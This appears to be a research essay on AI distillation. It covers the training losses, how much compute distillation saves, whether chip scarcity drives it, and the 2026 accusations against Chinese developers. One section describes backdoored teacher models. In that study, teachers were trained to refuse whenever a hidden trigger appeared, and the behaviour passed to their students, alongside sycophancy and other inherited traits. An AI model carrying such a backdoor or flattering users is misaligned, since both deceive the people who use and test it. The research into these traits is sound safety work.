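# Compute Scarcity, Distillation and the Alignment of Student Models

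## What distillation is and which behaviours it might pass on

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. Developers first used it to make small, cheap models that do most of what a big one does, and have since also used it to get capabilities from models that others built. In either case, the teacher's outputs also reflect its habits, such as which requests it declines and how readily it agrees with the person asking. A developer who wants only the teacher's ability in mathematics or coding may therefore get a student with some of those habits too.

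A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining fits the model's parameters, or weights, to a huge body of text. This yields a base model, which continues documents but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and partly by reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusals and conversational manner come mostly from post-training, and most distillation between companies also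 takes place at this stage.

### Three forms and their losses

Every form of distillation minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. The forms differ in where the training text comes from and how much of the teacher's prediction the student learns from.

In response distillation the teacher writes the text. The developer sends it prompts, keeps the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. Write $c_t$ for the prompt plus all the tokens before position $t$, and $p_S$ for the student's probabilities. For a teacher's answer $y$, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the form that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give for distillation by fine-tuning:

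$$L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same answer as the teacher. It uses the teacher's words but not the teacher's probabilities.

This method comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a small translation model to match a large one's probabilities over whole sentences. That would have meant summing over an exponential number of possible sentences, so they instead trained the student on one translation per sentence that the teacher scored highly. This worked even though, on their German–English data, a single such translation held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. For English to German, it worked better than matching the teacher word by word.

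Logit distillation uses the whole prediction. At each position the student learns to match the teacher's probability $p_T$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to the other:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid c_t)}{p_S(v \mid c_t)}$$

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being mistaken for a carrot. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match a large network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the large network's 67. In another run they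 removed every 3 from the student's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for pictures of other digits. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 98.6 per cent of them after the researchers adjusted a single parameter.

A toy case shows why the teacher's full distribution carries more information than one sampled token. Suppose a user makes a borderline request, and the teacher's probabilities for the first token of the answer are 0.6 for "Sure", 0.3 for "First" and 0.1 for "Sorry". The student starts at one third for each. A training step moves each logit in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. With the full distribution as the target, the three logits move by +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, all in the right direction. With one sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others.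 If that token is "Sure", the moves are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. If it is "Sorry", which happens one time in ten, they are −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67, and the step moves the student away from the teacher's most likely token.

The two kinds of step agree when averaged over many draws, which is why *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But the estimate is noisy. Estimating the 0.1 probability of refusing to within a percentage point (one standard error) takes about 900 draws at the same position, and the same position rarely comes up twice in ordinary training text. In nine examples out of ten, the student gets no sign that refusing was an option. The two kinds of step differ less where the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, because one draw then reveals most of the teacher's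 distribution.

Both of these forms usually train the student on text it did not write. Once deployed, the student continues from its own tokens, and after an early mistake it may be in a position that the teacher's answers never visited. In the worst case, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can cost on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the text and using the teacher to score it. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, in which the two models change places:

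$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_S(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid c_t)}{p_T(v \mid c_t)}\right]$$

Many implementations score only the token that the student sampled. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as an unbiased single-sample estimate of the inner sum. Thinking Machines gave a small student and a large teacher a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The tokens that began a wrong line of thought received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before.

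Swapping the two models in the divergence changes which student errors are penalised. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.67 to "Sure", 0.33 to "First" and 0 to "Sorry". Its forward divergence, the one in the logit loss, is infinite because the teacher gives 0.1 to "Sorry". Its reverse divergence is about 0.11. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the reverse form ignores anything the teacher would do that the student never does. A fairly direct inference from the loss is that on-policy distillation should be good at removing a habit that the student has and the teacher lacks, and poor at installing one that the student never shows.

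*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) stresses that the source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices. Developers can combine them in other ways, but the pairings above are the common ones.

### What a paying customer can use

Most customers use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that takes prompts and returns answers. Those answers are enough for response distillation. The other two forms need the teacher's probabilities, and the reliable way to get them is to run the teacher oneself, which requires its weights. Anyone with the hardware can therefore use all three forms with an open-weight model, though matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

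Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* states that distillation in the original, probability-matching sense is impossible through APIs because they don't expose the right information. This is very nearly true. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the request for log probabilities as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page offers log probabilities of the output tokens but warns that support varies by model. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's forum, developers quote an error message saying that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's cloud customers could see the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives.

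A few top alternatives would have covered the toy example completely, so this partial access is useful. It is much less useful for on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, because these features give probabilities for text the teacher wrote. Song and Zheng describe substitutes that outsiders can use. Some methods have the teacher continue a passage the student began. Others train a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's and use its output as a score, but this score rates the whole answer and doesn't provide probabilities for each token.

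Even the text may be incomplete. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and providers have become wary of showing that reasoning. Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation according to Interconnects, and Anthropic's API can return a summary instead of the full reasoning.

### Teachers that do not supply the answers

Developers now use the word distillation for training on almost any data that another model produces, including grades. A teacher can grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning then uses the grades as rewards. Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's traffic to its Claude models had this purpose. The teacher's judgement of what counts as a good answer enters the student's training data even if none of its prose does, so a teacher that favours flattering or cautious answers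 will reward the student for giving them.

A teacher can also write the problems or user requests that the student practises on. It then influences the student through its choice of subjects. A student that never sees a contentious request in training, for example, gets no practice in handling one. Or the teacher can clean data by filtering and rewriting existing text. Interconnects suggests that most distillation is of this fairly benign sort, in which a model uses many tokens to produce a few good tokens of training text. Here the teacher's preferences affect which text it keeps and how it rephrases that text. This influence is probably weaker than that of the teacher's answers, and harder to inspect.

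### A company's own models and other people's

None of these methods is improper in itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that large developers routinely distil their own best models into lighter ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. She added that academics distil commercial models too, and that the industry largely accepts this as long as the result does not compete with the teacher. OpenAI offers a distillation product and lets customers store outputs for use in it.

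Unauthorised distillation is distillation from another company's model against its terms of use. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The loss function is the same as in authorised distillation, but the developer has less access to the teacher. A company distilling its own model has the weights, knows how it trained the teacher and can run the same safety tests on both models. An outsider has only text from a system whose training it can only guess at. The company's student may also share a base model with the teacher, which matters for subliminal learning, the passing of a trait through data whose content is unrelated to it.

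### Refusals, values, sycophancy and hidden behaviours

Trait transfer occurs when a behavioural tendency of the teacher appears in the student, whether intended or not. Four kinds of behaviour matter most for safety, and each needs its own test.

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Researchers give the model a fixed set of prompts and report the share it refuses, usually with a second model as judge. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini give a yes-or-no verdict on every response. The meaning of the refusal rate depends on the prompts, because a high rate is good on harmful requests but a fault on harmless ones that merely sound alarming. A yes-or-no verdict is also poorly suited to answers that apologise and then comply.

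Values are the priorities a model shows in its answers when considerations conflict, such as a user's wishes and a third party's interests, or candour and kindness. The term also covers political leanings and simple likes and dislikes. Researchers usually measure values with forced choices, which they repeat with the options reordered so that they don't mistake a preference for the first option for a value. Judges can also rate open-ended answers. Neither method guarantees that the model will act on the same priorities during a long task.

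Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Researchers measure it by asking the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion and counting how often the answer moves towards that opinion, or by objecting to a correct answer and counting how often the model abandons it. Sycophancy is harder to measure in small students, because a model that was guessing will also change its answer under pressure.

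Hidden behaviours are those that ordinary testing does not reveal. They include abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. The clearest example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the results. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse whenever the trigger appeared. Their triggers were nonsense words, numbers and, in one version, the everyday words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. With that last trigger, the teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of the prompts. The comparison works only if the tester already knows the trigger, and a developer who buys a teacher's text generally does not know it.

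For all four, a raw score from the student is weak evidence that the trait was passed on, because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's behaviour somewhat. A better test compares the student with a second one trained in the same way by a teacher that lacks the trait. Mansurov and colleagues did this for knowledge of GPQA, a science test. A small student gained 3.5 points after training on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained on the test. A matching student gained 2.0 points when its teacher had not been trained on the test. The 1.5-point difference amounts to three of the test's 198 questions.

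Distillation raises two questions. The first is whether developers who are short of computing power rely on it more than those who have plenty. The second is how much of a model's refusals, values, sycophancy and any hidden behaviours carries over to a student trained on its outputs.

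## How much computing power distillation saves

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to distil only if distillation saves computing power, or compute. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, argues that buying a model's answers is in effect renting compute. A developer that is shorter of chips than of money, as Lambert thinks the leading Chinese companies are, can pay for an API instead of generating training text on its own chips. Getting round a ban on using an American model is also far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips. The argument applies outside China too, because a research cluster requires a large financial commitment in advance, while an API charges by use.

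Lambert also estimated how much text the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 might have produced. The two largest campaigns made about 16.4 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, but even at 2,000 the total would be 33 billion, still more than Olmo 3's set. How much of the text was useful is harder to estimate, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse.

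### An illustrative calculation

Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of the computing power needed. Running a model that uses $N$ parameters for each token takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and $N$ counts only those. Training takes about three times as many operations, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. Generating $D$ tokens of text therefore takes about $2ND$ operations, and training on them takes about $6ND$.

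Suppose the student has 32 billion active parameters and the teacher has 100 billion. Suppose also that each model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and that the teacher writes 200 billion tokens for the student. These figures are illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Operations | Whose chips do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the student on the teacher's text | 6 × 32 billion × 200 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | The student's developer |
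| Generate that text | 2 × 100 billion × 200 billion | 4.0 × 10²² | The teacher's owner |
| Pretrain the student | 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | The student's developer, or whoever released its base model |
| Pretrain the teacher | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | The teacher's owner |

Generating the text takes about as many operations as training on it, so a developer that buys the text roughly halves the compute it needs for this stage. This saving is small compared with the compute needed for pretraining. The developer could have generated 200 billion tokens with its own model for 1.3 × 10²² operations, a third of what the teacher needs, but it buys the teacher's text because that text is better. The main saving is therefore the compute needed to create a capable teacher, which includes the 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations in the last row, the teacher's reinforcement learning,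 and all the experiments that led up to the teacher.

Counting operations understates the computing time that generation takes. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers also discard or rewrite much of what they generate. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for recent hardware in training, would finish the 4.0 × 10²² operations in about 28,000 hours. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 used millions of GPU hours for synthetic data (training text that models wrote or processed). The two projects aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that renting is worth considerably more than the second row of the table implies.

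The same terms appear in a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the total cost of distillation as the sum of training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With the $2N$ rule and subscripts for student and teacher, this becomes

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

In the illustration, the last term is more than a hundred times the other two together, so whether distillation is worthwhile depends largely on whether the developer has to count that term. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's performance. They found that a developer who has to train a teacher for a single student gets a better student by using all the compute to train it directly. If the teacher already exists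 or will also serve other purposes, distillation produces a better student up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That amount grows with the size of the student.

These experiments used the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so they do not measure how much a finished model gains from training on bought answers. They also showed that improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher. The strongest model on sale may therefore not be the best teacher for a small student.

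### From the cost of a stage to the cost of a model

The overall saving depends on where the developer starts. A developer that pretrains its own student uses about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the teacher's pretraining. One that downloads an open-weight base model and fine-tunes it on bought text uses 3.8 × 10²², less than a two-hundredth of the teacher's pretraining. Neither ratio is between models of equal ability, though, and if the student is much less capable than its teacher, only part of the difference is a saving.

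Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that a developer needs several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, to come close to a stronger model through distillation. Ten is the relevant figure because Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI did together. Epoch AI calls some of its evidence shoddy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the process, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's smaller models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the larger ones, come close to them on many tests but often do worse on those that depend on recalling facts. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

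For a narrow skill, the saving can be much larger. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens from its reasoning model R1 to train several existing models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training the student with 32 billion parameters took 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations by the $6ND$ rule, a fiftieth of the fine-tuning run in the table. According to Epoch AI, this student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8, and 62.1 per cent on GPQA against R1's 71.5. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent on AIME.

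Epoch AI describes the method as matching R1's probabilities, while Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as plain fine-tuning on text that R1 wrote. Any paying customer of a model can fine-tune another model on its text, but R1's text included its full reasoning. A customer of a model that hides its reasoning would have less to train on.

### What a developer still has to pay for

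Bought answers cannot replace pretraining, mainly because pretraining requires so many tokens. The illustrative teacher would need 3 × 10²⁴ operations to write 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than it takes to pretrain the student on them. The customer would pay for that generation and still have to do the training. Lambert estimates that the two large campaigns involved about 1 to 3 per cent of that many tokens. A developer can avoid pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight base model, but then the quality of that model limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

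Reinforcement learning is harder to outsource for a different reason. The model has to learn from its own attempts. If another model writes them, the student is imitating that model, which is response distillation again. Lambert points out that generation takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning and can't come from another model. By the rules of thumb, generating an attempt takes only a third as many operations as training on it. In practice, generation still takes most of the computing power because it uses chips inefficiently and because many attempts may yield little to learn from.

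For reinforcement learning, the developer can buy tasks and grades from a teacher, which saves the effort of writing good problems and building a reliable judge. Anthropic listed generating tens of thousands of unique reinforcement learning tasks among the distillers' aims. The student must still work through every problem on its developer's chips, usually many times.

Distillation can also reduce the compute needed for experiments. According to Epoch AI, experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on them than on their final training runs. A teacher's answers reflect what its developer learned from experiments, so the student's developer can skip some of this work, including failed attempts. But it still has to run its own tests to find out which answers help the student and in what proportion to mix them with other data. Lambert calls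 this a research problem in its own right, and a developer with few chips will solve it more slowly.

### When the teacher's weights are at hand

The computing power needed is different for a developer that holds the teacher's weights, because it can use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores text the student has written. Scoring is quick because the text already exists, so the teacher can process all its tokens in parallel.

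For each token, the student needs about $2N_S$ operations to write it and $6N_S$ to train on it, and the teacher needs $2N_T$ to score it. If the teacher is the same size as the student, scoring adds a quarter to the operations reinforcement learning would use on the same text. If the teacher is four times as large, it uses as many operations as the student. Distillation therefore saves computing power only if it needs less text than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher gives the student a signal at every token.

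Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise the AIME score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 60 to 70 per cent. This took 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, split almost evenly between student and teacher. The researchers estimated that reaching 70 per cent by further fine-tuning on a teacher's text would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for the student and another 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher to write the text. On-policy distillation therefore used a ninth of the computing power if the text already existed, and about a thirtieth if it did not. The fine-tuning figure is an extrapolation that assumes the score would have kept rising at the same rate. The team also used a smaller teacher than the one whose operations it counted, because the smaller one worked slightly better.

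Qwen3's developers found that on-policy distillation had a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. According to their figures, quoted by Thinking Machines, 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning brought a student to 67.6 per cent on AIME, while 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4 per cent. None of these comparisons includes the computing power used to train the teacher.

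DeepSeek used on-policy distillation without any outside teacher to train its V4 models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this entirely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had previously trained one model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek first trains specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each through fine-tuning and then its own reinforcement learning. A single student then writes answers across all the fields, with more than ten specialists as its teachers. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from student to teachers, arranged so that the student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and coding from the coding specialist.

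DeepSeek compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens, at every position, because scoring only the sampled tokens takes less computation but often makes training unstable. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so the system stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, this output has 7,168 numbers per token, about an eighteenth of the vocabulary size. The system also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that it has to hold only one teacher's final prediction step in a chip's memory at a time.

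DeepSeek still uses reinforcement learning in this process, but to train the specialists, and it pays for all of that training. Distillation also doesn't reduce the computing power needed for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the illustrative teacher in the table. The distillation in V4's published recipe is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek depends on another company's models.

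Using several specialist teachers isn't a sign of scarcity either. Hugging Face found the same method in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from Nvidia, a chipmaker with plenty of chips. Developers adopted it largely because skills learned in one round of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next, and merging specialists avoids this.

### A substitute for chips or a complement to them

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having less of one makes a buyer want more of the other, and complements if it makes the buyer want less. Let $Q(K, D)$ be the quality of a student whose developer has $K$ chips and buys $D$ tokens of a teacher's output. In this simple model, with the price of tokens fixed, the answer depends on the sign of

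$$\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial K\,\partial D}$$

If it is negative, tokens and chips are substitutes, and an extra billion tokens helps most when chips are few; if it is positive, they are complements, and the extra tokens help most when chips are plentiful.

Lambert's rental argument treats distillation and computing power as substitutes, as does the common explanation of how Chinese models stay close to American ones. An article in Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. It also cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach the frontier with so much less compute. The scaling results of Busbridge and colleagues also fit this view, because an existing teacher helps a student of a given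 size only below a certain compute budget.

By contrast, Anthropic argues that extracting capabilities at scale itself requires advanced chips, so export controls limit both direct training and illicit distillation. This claim is convenient for Anthropic, which has long supported such controls. The same post describes distillation as a way to acquire capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost. Both statements can be true, because the usual cost is so large that a fraction of it can still involve a lot of chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts both that distillation partly circumvents the controls and that the controls limit how much of it a developer can do.

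Anthropic's claim about extraction is weak if taken literally, because the teacher's text is generated on the teacher's chips. At the rate assumed earlier, a thousand chips would finish the illustrative fine-tuning run in a little over a day, whereas pretraining the student would take them twelve weeks. The claim is much stronger when applied to the whole process of building a competitive model. A teacher's answers are more useful to a developer that can pretrain a good base model, test many mixtures of data and follow up with large-scale reinforcement learning, all of which require chips.

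The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when chips become scarcer. If bought outputs are a substitute for chips, developers should buy more of them, those with the fewest chips should increase their purchases most, and their models should fall behind by less than the loss of chips alone would suggest. Blocking access to teachers would then hurt developers with the fewest chips most. If outputs and chips are complements, developers should buy fewer outputs as chips run out, because they can no longer make good use of the text. New models should arrive later, and blocking access to teachers should matter less to a developer that has already lost its chips.

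The computing power that distillation saves probably differs by stage of training. Text bought from another developer's model replaces generating data in-house and some experiments, while pretraining and reinforcement learning make that text more valuable. A moderate shortage should therefore push developers towards distillation, since they would cut the work they can buy elsewhere and keep their chips for the rest. Under a severe shortage, a developer might give up pretraining and fine-tune someone else's base model. It would then depend on distillation more than ever, and distilled data could make up a larger share of its training even if it bought fewer tokens than before.

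News from 2026 does not clearly support one view over the other. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. If the accusation is true, Moonshot wanted both distillation and chips, but a company short of compute would want both even if each could partly replace the other.

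The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. So long a delay suggests that Moonshot could not easily make up for missing chips by buying answers from other models. But Moonshot also faces a crackdown on distillation, so it may expect to lose access to some of those answers too.

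## Whether developers short of chips distil more

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to distil, but those with the fewest chips do not necessarily distil most. The public evidence comes mainly from American companies that accuse Chinese competitors of training on their models' answers. These companies can count the requests they attribute to a competitor, but they cannot see how many chips it has, how much text it got from other teacher models or which answers it used.

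### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests concerned reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions. It apparently wanted answers to the political questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

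In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude. It told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba had no comment.

Anthropic published more figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It now attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the same three months. It also attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.AI) in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to the electronics maker Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. It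 accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in any count of SenseTime's own requests.

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. This is poor evidence of how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic was getting better at detecting such traffic. Its later figure for Alibaba is five times the earlier one, even though the two cover overlapping months, and some of the difference may be traffic that Anthropic had not yet traced in June.

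An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Most of Zhipu's requests, by Anthropic's account, had Claude clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, such as to help build environments for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic presents the practice as a way to collect training data, but answering customers with someone else's model also frees up a company's own chips. Some of this traffic could therefore reflect a shortage of chips for running models rather than for training them.

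OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning when R1 came out in early 2025. In February 2026 it told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google complained the same week of a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

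OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a further campaign that began in the first week of July and sought reasoning that the company's models do not show to users. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, calls the alleged distillation wide-scale, but 16,000 is less than a thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot over the summer. The two numbers probably measure different things, since OpenAI counted only attempts to extract reasoning, not all use of its models.

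### Attributions and replies

All these figures rest on the accusers' own attributions. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its findings, and in February it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this because the logs are private. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the July campaign, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence.

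Chinese officials have mostly defended the practice without disputing that it happens. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The regulators called distillation a standard technique. They were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

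Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gave a longer reply in May, accusing the Americans of a double standard. It points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, and that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's work is not really distillation, because Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had released for anyone to use. Alpaca and Vicuna are better examples, and they also fit the argument that scarcity encourages distillation, since university groups have far less computing power than OpenAI.

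The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest official claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' sophistication and scale, which they put at billions of tokens. That is a lot of text for post-training, but the amount of text bought does not by itself show how much of a model's ability came from it.

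The agencies also state that DeepSeek distilled American models to reduce its compute and research costs. If they are right about the motive, this directly supports the scarcity explanation. But some of their details are hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 could have helped train later versions of V3, but not the original R1.

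### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In its investigation of 17 November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The investigation is useful because it doesn't depend on the accusers' logs.

Some of the projects were small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate them, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on a set of 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported a more systematic process. They had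 GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that distillation attracts teams with little computing power because they can pay for an expensive query once, keep the answer if it is good, and reuse it to train a local system as often as they like. This is the most direct testimony on motive in the public record, but it comes from one person, and the same reasoning would appeal to any team that pays for queries, not just those short of computing power.

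AsiaOne's headline links distillation to tightening chip controls. The documents are weaker evidence for that link than for the spread of distillation, because Reuters did not compare them with documents from developers that have plenty of chips. They therefore can't show that scarcity makes distillation more common. Some also concern saving money on running models rather than saving training chips. In January 2026, for example, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation along with other kinds of training. A factory wants a small model because it is cheap to run, and it would want one even if the developer had all the training chips it could use.

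The choice of teacher is another reason for caution. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported in February 2026 that they had used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents. By then, GPT-4o was almost two years old and well behind the best models. The researchers apparently wanted a convenient source of good examples for a narrow task, which is a common reason to distil anywhere.

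### Fewer teachers and fewer chips in November 2026

The ideal natural experiment for testing whether scarcity drives distillation would be an outside event that took chips from some developers but not others, without changing anyone's access to teacher models. The events of autumn 2026 come closer to this than anything before them, but they changed access to both chips and teacher models at nearly the same time.

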